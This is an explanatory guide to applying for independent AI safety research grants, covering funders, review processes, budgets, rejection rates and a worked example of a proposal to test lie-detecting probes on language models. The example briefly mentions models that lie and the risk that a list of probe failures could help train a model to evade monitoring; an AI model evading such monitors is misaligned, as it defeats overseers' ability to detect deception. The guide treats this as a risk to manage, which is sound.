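# Writing a strong grant application for independent AI safety research

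## Who funds independent AI safety research and how they read applications

AI safety research is work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes experiments on how models behave, mathematical theory, and studies of how governments might regulate the companies that build these systems. An independent researcher does this work outside a university, company or institute, and so has no employer to provide a salary, a lab budget or computers for experiments. A grant provides some of these, usually for a few months to a year.

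Grants mostly pay for people's time. The categories in *Rapid Grants*, a program of the training organization BlueDot Impact, are typical of small grants: living costs, compute (computing power for experiments), software tools, conference travel, and meetups. Grants also let people try a new direction. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software startup before he took a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety. He planned to work through introductory projects, but dropped the plan when the biosecurity group SecureBio offered him an internship, and now works there full-time. He estimates that without the grant he would have made the move several months later. Some grants support exploratory research, where nobody can name the useful result, or even the exact question, in advance.

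### Where the money is

The largest funders in AI safety mostly choose their grantees themselves. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders and estimates how much each will give in 2026. The top five (Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation) will give an estimated $1.65 billion in total, and none of them runs a general open application. The six funders that do run one will give roughly $140 million in total. These estimates are rough and count some money twice, because funders give through each other, but the gap is more than tenfold, so even large errors would not close it.

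Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of the total, though that sum also covers other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* warns that it rarely funds unsolicited proposals. It does issue requests for proposals, which are public calls for applications on topics it has chosen. It also runs Project Tailwind, which invites founders to send an expression of interest. This is a short first-stage application, after which a funder asks promising applicants for a full proposal. Tailwind funding starts at $200,000 and is meant for creating new organizations, so it is of little use to one person with a six-month plan.

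Manifund reports that Coefficient handed its program for individuals changing careers to BlueDot on 4 September 2026, although Coefficient's site still listed the program in mid-November. Some people lost a possible source of funding in the handover. Coefficient paid for master's degrees and doctorates and accepted applicants from any country, whereas BlueDot generally does not fund degrees and cannot send money to 23 countries, including China, India and Russia.

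That leaves the funders below. BlueDot's terms come from its *Grants* and *Career Transition Grants*, as of late November 2026. Most of the other funders' terms are Manifund's figures from 1 November. The time given for the Transformative AI Fund's form comes from EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, which predates that fund and describes its parent fund's general form. The one-week figure for Speculation Grants comes from the listing *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*.

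| Funder or program | Grant size | Application | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | about 15 minutes | about 5 days |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | about 45 minutes | about 2 weeks |
| BlueDot Seed Grants (new projects and organizations) | $20,000–$200,000 | about 45 minutes | about 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) | typically $10,000–$150,000, rarely above $300,000 | under an hour | 6–8 weeks, with a warning of longer waits |
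| Manifund | up to $500,000 | a public proposal | days at best; the applicant sets the deadline |
| Lightcone Commons | no set range | four sections | about 2 months after the first deadline; monthly rounds planned |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no published range | 1–3 page proposal and a CV | first response within 21 days (target) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) Speculation Grants | no published range | one form, which also enters the next main round | a week at the fastest, no fixed timeline |

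Grant ceilings can be a misleading guide to the size of a typical award. By 24 November, BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 Rapid Grants, an average of about $3,200 each. Its Career Transition Grants average about $63,000. BlueDot does not require applicants to have taken one of its courses, but it says course participants and active members of the AI safety community are more likely to get a Rapid Grant. Since the start of November, it has also listed separate Media Grants for journalists and other creators.

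The GTR AI Safety Fund is the newest of these. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched it in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, and it funds people at any career stage, in any country. Lightcone Commons stops taking applications for its second round three weeks before the round closes in mid-December, so an application sent in December should go into the following round.

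A small amount of funding is also retroactive, meaning that funders pay for finished work based on its results. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, had paid out $75,000 in such prizes by the end of September 2026. Researchers can't cover their current living expenses with a possible future prize, so the written application remains the main route to funding for most independent researchers.

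### The fund behind most of the advice

Much of the written advice on applying for these grants comes from the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in August 2026. According to EA Funds, the grantmaking program that housed it, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Individuals could apply at any time without an introduction, and in 2017 few other funders worked on AI safety. The managers therefore had many small applications to generalize from, and they published reports on what they funded. Their advice is somewhat dated, because the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but its public database shows only 20 for 2025.

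Caleb Parikh, the fund's outgoing head, gave his reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Other funders had by then set up large programs for small grants. He doubted that full-time grantmaking builds the deep knowledge needed to spot good ideas that others overlook, and he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable. The grants that most excited him often went to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to policy, which were legally awkward for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time he began shaping what he would consider to fit the host's constraints. The managers closed the fund instead of passing on its name because they thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people.

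Some of those people still read applications. Parikh and Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, now evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons, which Habryka founded. Several former managers also work part-time for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, but that fund currently supports only projects it finds itself. Lightcone Commons is therefore the better choice for an applicant who wants former LTFF managers to read their application.

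The Transformative AI Fund took over the LTFF's niche with a seed grant of about $0.9 million and a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It practises hits-based giving, which means making many risky grants and expecting a few large successes to justify the rest. As of 1 November it had published none of its grants, so outsiders could judge it only by its stated intentions. It promises a first report before the end of the year.

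### One application, three ways of deciding

Suppose a software engineer wants to spend six months testing whether a method for reading a model's internal workings still works on newer models. She asks for $60,000 to cover rent, compute and one conference.

An applicant will write much the same things wherever she applies. Lightcone Commons requires four sections, covering what the applicant is working on, what she would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. BlueDot's career form covers recent work, the proposed transition, milestones, the budget and a theory of change. A theory of change, which some forms call the path to impact, is the series of steps by which a project is supposed to lead to a good outcome, in this case less risk from AI. People disagree about whether every applicant should have to supply one. Funders use the questions about people and past work to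 assess the applicant's track record, which is evidence from past work, tests or references that she can do what she proposes. They use the questions about what the money would change to assess counterfactual impact, which is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it.

BlueDot's staff first check whether the engineer has picked the right program and redirect her if not. If the application looks promising, they may read a work sample, ask her a follow-up question, consult an expert or call a reference, though they say they do so only where the answer could change the decision. They interview selected applicants about any remaining doubts. Then they agree with her on the amount, the length and any milestones. The grant requires her to work full-time, send weekly progress updates, attend regular check-ins and submit a final report. If she takes a full-time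 job partway through, she must return the unspent money.

BlueDot's total of Rapid Grants rose by 181 between 1 and 24 November, or about eight a day, not counting the applications it rejected. The organization has around 20 people and also teaches courses. The application form takes 15 minutes to fill in, and staff probably read it quickly.

**A single regrantor.** On Manifund, the engineer posts her proposal publicly. She sets a minimum amount and a deadline, signs a grant agreement, and receives the money if donors reach the minimum in time, according to Manifund. Some donors are regrantors, who make grants at their own discretion from a budget given to them by a funder or platform. One regrantor who likes the proposal can fund it without convincing a committee, so a grant can go through in days. Marcus Abramovitch, for example, leads a $500,000 fund on the platform that mostly makes grants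 of $25,000 to $150,000 and decides in about a week.

Regrantors don't have to read public proposals, so a proposal can go unanswered until its deadline passes. A fund that takes applications will normally tell applicants if it rejects them. Posting a proposal does reach some donors who don't take applications. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, takes none, yet it made 28 grants worth $2.77 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, when about $7 million moved through the whole platform.

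SFF and Lightcone Commons both use the **S-Process**, in which evaluators rank projects, funders choose which evaluators to follow, and funders who want the same project split its cost. This addresses a problem that *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of an earlier program that used the same software, called "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay first and the applicant waits for all of them.

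Staff at Lightcone Commons screen the engineer's application when it arrives. They add several ratings of one to five stars, subject tags, and a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote the text (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Each evaluator then ranks the projects they have assessed by priority and judges how much each should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can rank projects themselves, but they can also rank evaluators and have their money allocated according to those evaluators' priorities. Habryka suggests that funders who don't know the evaluators spend about ten hours on their notes and debates, and that funders who want to judge projects directly spend 50 hours. Many funders may therefore never open the engineer's application, and its funding may depend on what one or two evaluators wrote about it.

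Suppose two funders want to support the engineer. Funder A is giving away $2 million in the round and is willing to see her project funded up to a total of $30,000. Funder B is giving away $1 million and is willing to go up to the full $60,000. They split the first $30,000 in proportion to their budgets, so A pays $20,000 and B pays $10,000. B then covers the remaining $30,000 alone, which brings its share to $40,000, twice what A pays, from half the budget. The engineer gets the full $60,000 even though the richer funder would have stopped at half that amount.

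She can sometimes get money before the round finishes. Lightcone Commons has direct grantors, who can pay immediately from their own budgets. If one had advanced her $10,000, the first $10,000 of her award from the round would refill that grantor's budget, and she would receive the other $50,000. SFF's Speculation Grants work similarly. About 40 people each have $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and SFF says each person's budget grows or shrinks depending on how highly the S-Process later values their grants. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the project a place in SFF's next main round. Lightcone Commons doesn't require applicants to have an early grant to enter its round.

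S-Process evaluators have little time for each application. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who evaluated for SFF in 2026, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that SFF expected about 30 hours from each evaluator in a round of more than 200 applications. That leaves under nine minutes per application, even before subtracting time for meetings and write-ups. He worked more than 30 hours, as he has in every round, and still felt badly short of time. Lightcone Commons asks new evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours in their first round and 20 to 30 in each later one, and it lets them skip fields they don't know. Mowshowitz plans to skip anything outside his core interests. If an application falls outside every evaluator's interests, the screening staff may be the only people who read it.

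## What grantmakers ask an application to show

A grantmaker reading a stranger's application has to judge, usually in little time, whether the applicant can do the project and whether doing it would matter. *Meta Charity Funders: What you need to know when applying* comes from a circle of about ten donors who support organizations that help other charities. They read applications alongside their normal jobs and have about 100 hours between them for the first review of a whole round. According to EA Funds, Lowe Lundin led that circle before he took over the Transformative AI Fund, so the guide's tips may reflect what he looks for now.

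The person who reads an application most closely may also have to convince colleagues, so an applicant is partly writing material for a sympathetic reader to reuse. According to the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one investigator scores each application from -5 to +5 and writes an assessment of it. Other managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. If the investigator gives +5 and two colleagues give +2 and +1, the average is 2.67, and the fund could approve or reject the grant.

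Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, has the most explicit criteria. Staff first assessed the theory of change, the track record and the applicant's strategic judgement, meaning the ability to make sensible decisions under uncertainty. Later they also considered the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. The scale criterion counted against lone researchers, because Coefficient preferred first grants of at least $200,000 a year and generally favoured people working with an institution. Nearly every funder uses the other criteria, though the wording differs.

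Advisers disagree about how much to write. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety began with a 300-word expression of interest. That call closed on 15 April 2025, with a grace period to 15 July, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, did not list it among its open programs in September 2026. The sample proposal from Meta Charity Funders is much longer, with numerical goals, a one-year plan, and lists of the team's strengths and weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote advice for charities applying to SFF after his first round as an evaluator in 2021, recommends giving less detail at first and more if somebody asks.

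In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth says his applications to the Long-Term Future Fund took about a day each. He could write them quickly because he had already explained his ideas in public posts. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who wished applicants would write as if they were emailing him their plans, rather than for the general public. A sensible compromise is to draft a 300-word version first, link to anything longer, and expand only the parts a funder's form requires.

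The invented software engineer from earlier wants to spend six months testing an interpretability method, which is a way of reading a model's internal workings. She has never published a paper. Her method is a probe, a small program that learns to recognize something, in this case lying, from the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. She counts a false statement as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in a neutral setting.

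### A concrete plan

Caleb Parikh, then at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that he likes to see a concrete plan, even a basic one, and to hear about any tests the applicant has already run. He was replying to *Any tips on applying for EA funding?* (September 2024), a forum post by Eevee, who was planning an independent AI safety project. BlueDot sets a similar minimum for small grants to participants in its project course, who should be able to say briefly how their idea relates to AI safety, which experiments they would run first and roughly what those would cost.

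The engineer's first draft falls short of that:

> I will research interpretability, focusing on detecting deception in advanced AI. I will review the literature, run experiments on several models and share my findings with the safety community.

Hundreds of people could have written this, and nobody could tell in six months whether she had done it. Her second draft is better:

> I will test whether probes that detect lies in an older language model also work on newer ones. I will train the same kind of probe on three models that anyone can download, one older and two newer. I will measure how many lies each probe catches when it is set to raise a false alarm on 1 true statement in 100. I will compare the probes with a separate language model that reads only the transcript. I will not try to make the models more honest. Last month I trained a small probe on the older model over two weekends;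 the code is linked.

The comparison with a transcript reader is the most persuasive detail. Open Philanthropy said in its 2025 call that researchers had found few cases where interpretability methods beat methods that don't use a model's internals, and it asked for tests of how useful probes are for monitoring. The call is closed, but its 21 research areas still show which questions one large funder thought worth answering. Saying what she will leave out also helps. Coefficient Giving looked for examples of nearby questions outside a project's scope, and for a sense of how firm the answers were likely to be.

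A concrete plan can still carry a risk of failure. Mowshowitz describes a charity that pitched an unexciting project it could reliably finish, when he would have cared only about its more ambitious, less developed idea. The ARM Fund likewise accepts a high risk of failure when success could be very valuable. It is more cautious about projects that could do harm, for instance by speeding up AI progress or making a dangerous system look safe.

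Coefficient Giving wanted applicants to pick out the serious risks rather than list every conceivable one. The engineer could write one sentence about the risk that a company trains a model against her probe and ends up with a model that lies in ways the probe misses.

### Milestones

BlueDot asks applicants for its career grants to list the outputs, tests and decision points they expect. It also expects plans to change, and uses its check-ins with grantees to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the work. A useful milestone is therefore something a stranger can check, with a date attached. The engineer might offer these:

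| Month | Work | Result by the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduce a published lie-detecting probe on the older model | Public code and a score to set beside the published one |
| 2 | Train the same probe on two newer models | Catch rates for all three models |
| 3 | Give the same transcripts to a second language model | A short public report comparing the two methods, then a decision |
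| 4 | Test the probe on longer tasks in which a model uses tools | Catch rates on those tasks |
| 5 | Examine the lies that the probe misses | A list of failure types, with examples |
| 6 | Write up the work and get comments from two researchers | A finished report, code and data |

She should set a rule for the decision at the end of month 3 before she has results to defend. She could promise to continue only if, on at least one newer model, the probe catches 5 or more lies in every 100 that the transcript reader misses. If it passes on one model but not the other, she spends months 4 and 5 finding out why. If it fails on both, she takes two weeks to publish the negative result and stops. At $6,000 a month, that would leave $15,000 of her living costs unspent, plus any leftover compute money, and she should offer to return both.

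The Meta Charity Funders sample application includes a section titled "Signs we should shut down". Its fictional applicant, a Hogwarts student raising money for charity among wizards, would close her project if she met less than 80% of her targets or was offered a high-value job after graduating. Including such a rule in the application may also prevent a dispute later, since recipients of BlueDot's Rapid Grants need written approval for any material change to the agreed work.

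Admitting that the project might stop early shouldn't put off a funder that expects failures. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes its funding as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure".

Delivery matters because it is one of the few things a funder can easily check afterwards. In *Austin's Scores*, his notes on judging a set of finished forecasting projects, Austin Chen writes that much of the judging turned out to be "did they actually deliver the thing they said they wanted to do", although he had expected to spend his time on questions like how to compare the value of a blog post with that of a software tool. Three projects accounted for almost all the value, and Chen had misjudged two of them from their applications. He had doubted that one team would ship anything, and thought the other project looked like a scam. This was only one round in one field, but it suggests that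 an early milestone helps most when an applicant's idea sounds odd, because a doubtful funder can check it before spending much money.

### Track record

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, advises applicants to give evidence that they are good candidates, including credentials, past projects, references and anything else that makes success more likely. Meta Charity Funders considers the people involved and their past achievements to be among the strongest predictors of success, and asks applicants to support their claims with data.

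According to Wentworth's summary of Habryka's view, an applicant usually needed one of three things to win a research grant from the Long-Term Future Fund: an application that showed a clear understanding of the problem and a real strategy, a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. Few applications showed it on their own, so Wentworth tells newcomers to start with public writing that explains their reasoning and gives examples before the general argument.

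An applicant without a paper can publish a post instead. BlueDot also accepts evidence from other fields if the work is strongly analogous. Coefficient Giving was open to researchers without a track record if the project was promising and tightly scoped. It said that naming advisers with relevant experience could help.

The engineer might write:

> I have not published research. For three years I have run the system that detects failures in my company's payment software. It handles 2 million transactions a day, and I cut its false alarms by 60%. The probe I built last month catches 41 of 100 lies at the false-alarm rate above, and I explain in the linked post why I think it misses the rest. Dr. A., who works on probes, has read that post and agreed to comment on my results each month. She is willing to be a reference.

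These invented figures would help her application more than calling herself passionate and hard-working, and reporting the 59 missed lies makes the other results easier to believe. Mowshowitz adds that applicants should lead with their best work, since a hurried evaluator may open only one link. A page listing fifteen unfinished repositories would be a poor choice for that link.

### Budget

The engineer's original $60,000 was a round number. When she itemizes the project and drops the conference, the total falls to $44,000. She also prices a shorter version:

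| | Six months | Three months |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs at $6,000 a month | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| Compute | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Reserve of 10% | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$44,000** | **$22,000** |

The three-month version ends at her decision point, so a cautious funder could pay for a complete piece of work and decide later whether to fund the rest. Without its reserve, it would cost $20,000, the maximum for a Rapid Grant.

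Each budget line needs a brief explanation. For instance, if renting a suitable processor costs $2 an hour, $4,000 buys 2,000 hours, and she can say how she would divide them among the three models. The reserve covers failed runs, transfer fees and exchange costs, and she would return any unused money. She should also check whether $6,000 a month is enough after tax. BlueDot states that its career grants are not salaries and that it cannot give tax advice.

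A reader's comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* quotes the fund's managers as saying they commonly offer grantees, especially new and unproven ones, about 70% of what those grantees would expect to earn in industry. By that rule of thumb, her $6,000 a month for living costs, or $72,000 a year, matches an industry salary of about $103,000. An experienced engineer in an expensive city could justify more.

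Advice conflicts on how much money to request. Mowshowitz tells charities to request enough to work comfortably, plus a generous maximum, because SFF's process tends to give more to those who ask for more. He treats the budget mainly as a sanity check. Meta Charity Funders considers the ratio of track record or expected upside to the amount requested. It hesitates to give about $150,000 or more to new projects with little track record.

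Some of this difference arises because Mowshowitz was writing for charities, at a time when he thought donors had more money than good places to put it. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, he recalls seeing few great opportunities in 2021 but many by 2024. An individual without a paper should probably follow the more cautious advice. Neither source recommends asking for too little, though. Meta Charity Funders warns that applicants who badly underestimate their costs will probably fail to deliver even with the grant. The engineer's $44,000 is well below the level that worries this funder, and she has no reason to reduce the rent in her budget to look modest.

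### Counterfactual impact

Funders differ in how much counterfactual impact they require. For its career development and transition funding, Coefficient Giving looks for people who cannot otherwise find sufficient funding, or whose other funding comes with serious restrictions. It warns that it may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which is for researchers at universities and nonprofits, asks for research that would not happen without its grant. BlueDot is more lenient and will consider applicants who could move into the field without a grant, as long as the money would improve the timing, focus, ambition, quality or likelihood of that move.

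Parikh asks applicants why a grant would be better than a job, an internship or a training program. He accepts that it might be worse, if the applicant isn't ready for those yet. The engineer should answer with specifics:

> I could do this work one day a week alongside my job. Six months full-time is about 130 working days, so it would take two and a half years, and the "newer" models would be out of date before I finished. I have applied to one research program, which starts in July. If it accepts me, I will finish the three-month version first and return the rest of the money.

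That is more convincing than "this research will not happen without your support", which a reader cannot check and which may not be true.

Parikh also likes applicants to approach several funders. This surprised Nanda, who could see how it helped the applicant but not why a grantmaker should care. Whatever Parikh's reason, the engineer should apply to more than one funder and tell each about the others. SFF asks applicants on its form why obvious funders are missing from their list of supporters. Mowshowitz says a newcomer who doesn't know who those funders are can say so.

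### Theory of change

Coefficient Giving assessed a theory of change by asking whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and whether that strategy justified the proposed activities. The second question is easy to neglect. An applicant might write movingly about the dangers of deceptive AI without explaining why the project should train probes on three particular models.

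Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among newcomers to the field is having no idea what its main obstacles are or how their work would help. He suggests answering two questions inspired by the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth guesses that a large majority of applicants with clear answers got funded, though he stresses that some without them did too. He also warns against inventing a justification for a project chosen for other reasons, which he associates with academic grant writing.

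Mowshowitz similarly advises applicants to choose one story about their impact and give the real reason for the work, even if it sounds strange. In SFF's process, one excited evaluator can be enough to get an application funded, so hedging to please everyone is a poor strategy.

Not all grantmakers require a complete theory of change. Parikh wants one, mostly as a sign that the applicant has thought about how the project fits into a larger plan and a career, but he says none of his suggestions is a condition of funding. The ARM Fund prefers a clear theory of change but will support sufficiently good projects with a vaguer one. It also values grants that funders can learn from. Its team's first grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, was partly a test of whether such videos could work, at a time when other funders were sceptical.

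For someone new to research, the most honest theory of change may be mainly about their own development. Nanda thinks a newcomer's independent project is fairly unlikely to produce research that matters, because good research is hard. Most of the benefit comes from building skills, finding out whether the work suits them, and getting a job or doing better projects afterwards. He thinks the application should discuss this openly. The applicant still needs a good research plan, since he thinks people learn most when they sincerely try to do good research.

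The engineer can put both routes in one paragraph:

> Companies that monitor their models for lying need to know whether their detectors still work after each new release. If probes catch lies that a transcript reader misses, a monitoring team can add a probe with little effort. If they don't, the team can spend its time on something else. In month 3 I will send my results to two such teams and ask what further evidence would persuade them to change their setup. The weakest part of this plan is that they may already have better private results, or may ignore an outsider's. Even then, I will have learned to run this kind of experiment and will have public work to show. I plan to apply for research engineering jobs in month 6. If the project goes badly because I turn out to dislike research, I will go back to software and say so in my final report.

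## Why applications are rejected

Most applications for small AI safety grants fail. The clearest recent figures come from a $1 million round in July 2026 by grantmaking.ai, a public platform for donors and projects. Manifund, which distributed the money, reports that the round funded 33 of 581 applications (5.7%), with an average grant of $30,303. The launch post, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, listed grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for work on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

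The organizers screened out 143 applications, about a quarter. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the rest and did not endorse roughly 350. At least 58 endorsed applications still got nothing, since the round made only 33 grants. Funding all 91 at the average size would have cost about $2.8 million. The round didn't have enough money for all the projects its reviewers liked, although one organizer had said when it opened that there seemed to be more funding around than great applicants. That may be true of the field as a whole. The organizers had announced no second round by 1 November.

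Other open rounds have had similar odds. The writer Scott Alexander's 2025 ACX Grants round funded 42 of 654 applications (6.4%), on subjects from AI to cattle parasites (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025). He expects the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027. The Corrigibility Research Fund chose eight of more than 100 applications in its first round.

The Long-Term Future Fund funded only about one in six applicants in the second half of 2021. It received 35 applications a month (Bergal, 2023), or about 200 in total, and made 34 grants. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, reported a 54% acceptance rate for the same period, but that excluded desk rejections, the applications a funder turns down without a full review. The fund probably desk-rejected around two-thirds of applicants. By early 2023 it was receiving 90 applications a month and had less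 to spend. Its new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022.

SFF also eliminates many applications early. Over 95% of the applications its evaluators assessed in past rounds had already won a Speculation Grant, so an applicant who fails to get one has little reason to wait for the main round. Applicants who propose clearly relevant work and state exactly what the money would pay for should beat these averages, because many of their competitors do neither.

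### Faults an applicant can fix

Tom Barnes, a grantmaker, says he very rarely thinks an applicant has thought too much about their path to impact. He also often sees applications with too little information. Missing information matters most for projects near the funding bar, where a few basic facts could settle the decision, and least for projects that are obviously great or terrible. Irrelevant detail also hurts an application by distracting from the main case. The software engineer's first draft, which promised to "research interpretability", would fail because it gives too little thought to the path to impact and too little information. Adding three pages on the history of deep learning would weaken it further by distracting from the main case.

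An application that lacks evidence of the applicant's ability is hard to fix quickly. Lightcone Commons warns its donors that there are few reliable signs of a good grant, and that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively. A reader who expects exaggeration will give little weight to claims without evidence.

Markus Englund's application in Alexander's 2025 round is a good example of the alternative. He proposed software that detects fabricated data, a kind of project Alexander often likes but doesn't always expect to succeed. Englund had already built the tool and scanned 92 published papers. He found irregularities in five, which led to two published corrections and one likely retraction. Alexander gave him $50,000 to scan another 20,000 papers. The engineer's weekend probe provides the same kind of evidence on a smaller scale.

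Some applicants would be better off with a job or a training program, which is why Caleb Parikh asks them to compare those options with a grant. A beginner who needs weekly supervision is also hard for a funder to support, because the grantmaker would have to find a mentor or do the mentoring, whereas a training program already has mentors. An applicant can solve this by arranging an adviser in advance, but someone who doesn't know whom to ask should probably apply to a program first.

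Reviewers may also reject a project because it could cause harm. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, reviewers in an earlier round sometimes worried that terrorists, dictators or researchers trying to make AI more powerful would use a successful project in ways the applicant couldn't foresee. Applicants can sometimes address this concern by changing how they release their results. The engineer's planned list of the kinds of lies her probe misses could help someone train a model to evade it. She could offer to show the list to monitoring teams before deciding how much to publish.

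### Reasons to try another funder

Some applications are rejected because the applicant is ineligible. The Mercor AI Safety Fund, for instance, has $5 million for safety research and accepts applications at any time, but it pays only institutions in the US or UK, so an independent researcher could be ineligible however strong the application. Reading the eligibility rules takes about ten minutes and will prevent most rejections of this kind.

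Legal and payment problems can be harder for applicants to foresee. Some donors on Lightcone Commons can make only charitable grants, so staff check whether an individual's work qualifies. If it does, they can provide fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity takes legal responsibility for the money. Lightcone Commons also says it is close to impossible to send money to Russia or India, so applicants there may want to ask about payment before spending a day on the form.

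Charity law rarely blocks a project that a funder wants to support. The ARM Fund sends approved grants to separate reviewers for legal checks, and almost all the grants pass. Bergal and colleagues referred two grants, totaling $110,000, to private funders.

A funder may also reject an application because nobody on its team can judge the work. Alexander turned down ideas he considered great because his team couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, had complicated conflicts of interest, or didn't have enough money. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor says he passed over projects that excited him because he thought other people could evaluate them more easily. He also backed two projects that he believes Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on. An applicant with an unusual method may therefore do better with a funder or evaluator who already knows it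 than with a generalist.

Funders sometimes object to something outside the application. In October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, whose advice to newcomers appears earlier, citing public statements that it called "contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant. Evaluators also recommended other applications in that year's main round that the company running the process did not support. The company says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

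### Decent projects that miss the bar

A project can be relevant, feasible and harmless and still be rejected. Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches where AI safety donations do the most good and advises donors, explains why in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026). He says many of his points come from reasoning rather than experience, but a commenter who had been a grantmaker for two and a half years agreed with much of the post.

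One argument for rejecting decent applications starts from the bar, which is the value a funder expects from the next-best use of its money. If a grantmaker moves $1 million to a project worth ten times the bar, the gain over the next-best use is $9 million of value. If she moves it to a project worth 1.5 times the bar, the gain is $500,000, an eighteenth as much. She should therefore spend a spare day looking for outstanding projects rather than working out whether a decent one falls just above or below the bar. As a result, a decent project can go unfunded without anyone concluding that it is bad.

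Grantmakers also have little spare time. Coefficient Giving published a post in 2026 titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied.

Stein-Perlman also worries about the winner's curse. If several funders could support a project and only one wants to, the others may know something bad about it. He addresses this by asking them. An applicant can help by saying who else has seen the proposal and why any of them refused. For example, explaining that a funder refused because it doesn't fund individuals removes the suspicion that it found a problem with the project.

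Stein-Perlman is more encouraging about small grants. He would fund a small project if it is within scope, seems great, and could do no worse than waste the money. But he says he isn't good at finding such projects, and he thinks a fair share of the small projects in his area could do real damage.

The Long-Term Future Fund showed what the edge of its bar looked like in a 2024 post describing grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. It fictionalized the details to protect applicants. Four of the entries were for stipends to do research:

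| Project | Cost | Applicants' record |
|---|---|---|
| Six months on deception in language models and their awareness of their own situation | $60,000 | Papers in major machine learning venues; ran a technical volunteering program that grew from 20 to over 150 people |
| A test of goal-directed behaviour in language models, by three people over three months | $65,000 | Peer-reviewed papers; over 25,000 test cases contributed to public benchmarks |
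| Weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs | $6,000 | Published research; open-source interpretability tools; a full-time job in industry |
| Eight months on how alliances form in AI governance | $40,000 | Over 50 long interviews; experience leading research teams; mentors for the project |

The fund didn't say which of these applications it accepted or why, but all of the applicants had substantial records. Evidently, neither a published paper nor a small funding request was enough to make an application a clear accept.

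Cost can still matter for borderline applications, because the fund described its threshold partly in terms of cost-effectiveness. A project that achieves the same result for 25% less money is a third more cost-effective. If the engineer expects to learn most of what matters by month 3, she should lead with the three-month version of her project.

### Applications written with AI

Some funders now reject applications because AI appears to have written them. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind automatically filters out such submissions. Few independent researchers will encounter that filter, but Lightcone Commons gives every application an AI-detection score.

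In a forum discussion, *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* (NickLaing, 2026), the grantmaker Michael St Jules was asked about applications written entirely by AI and said he preferred human writing. He finds it hard to tell whether an applicant used AI only to phrase her own ideas or also to supply the ideas and reasoning. The difference matters because "grants are bets on the grantees' abilities, not just the project idea". He also talks to applicants and looks at their other work, so the text isn't his only evidence. He would reject an application that looked AI-written, or ask for a new one, if the project depended on communicating with people who dislike AI writing, though this hadn't yet happened.

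Using AI seems to have helped researchers win grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Times Higher Education's *AI helped researchers win NIH grants. Will science suffer?* (2026) describes an analysis of thousands of applications to the NIH and the National Science Foundation, including some confidential applications that had failed. An analysis of past applications can't easily separate the effect of AI from other differences between applicants who use it and those who don't.

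The result is also a poor guide to small AI safety grants. A university scientist sends the NIH a long, formal application, and help with polishing it could plausibly matter. The engineer is sending a page or two to someone who may want it to read like an email and who sees a lot of AI-written text at work.

Even where AI helps an application, the advantage may not last. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, argue that as polished prose becomes less informative, reviewers may give more weight to early data, established collaborations and evidence that applicants can deliver. They worry that this will favour people who have already had funding, because such evidence takes time and money to produce. A newcomer would probably gain more from spending an evening running one more test than polishing sentences.

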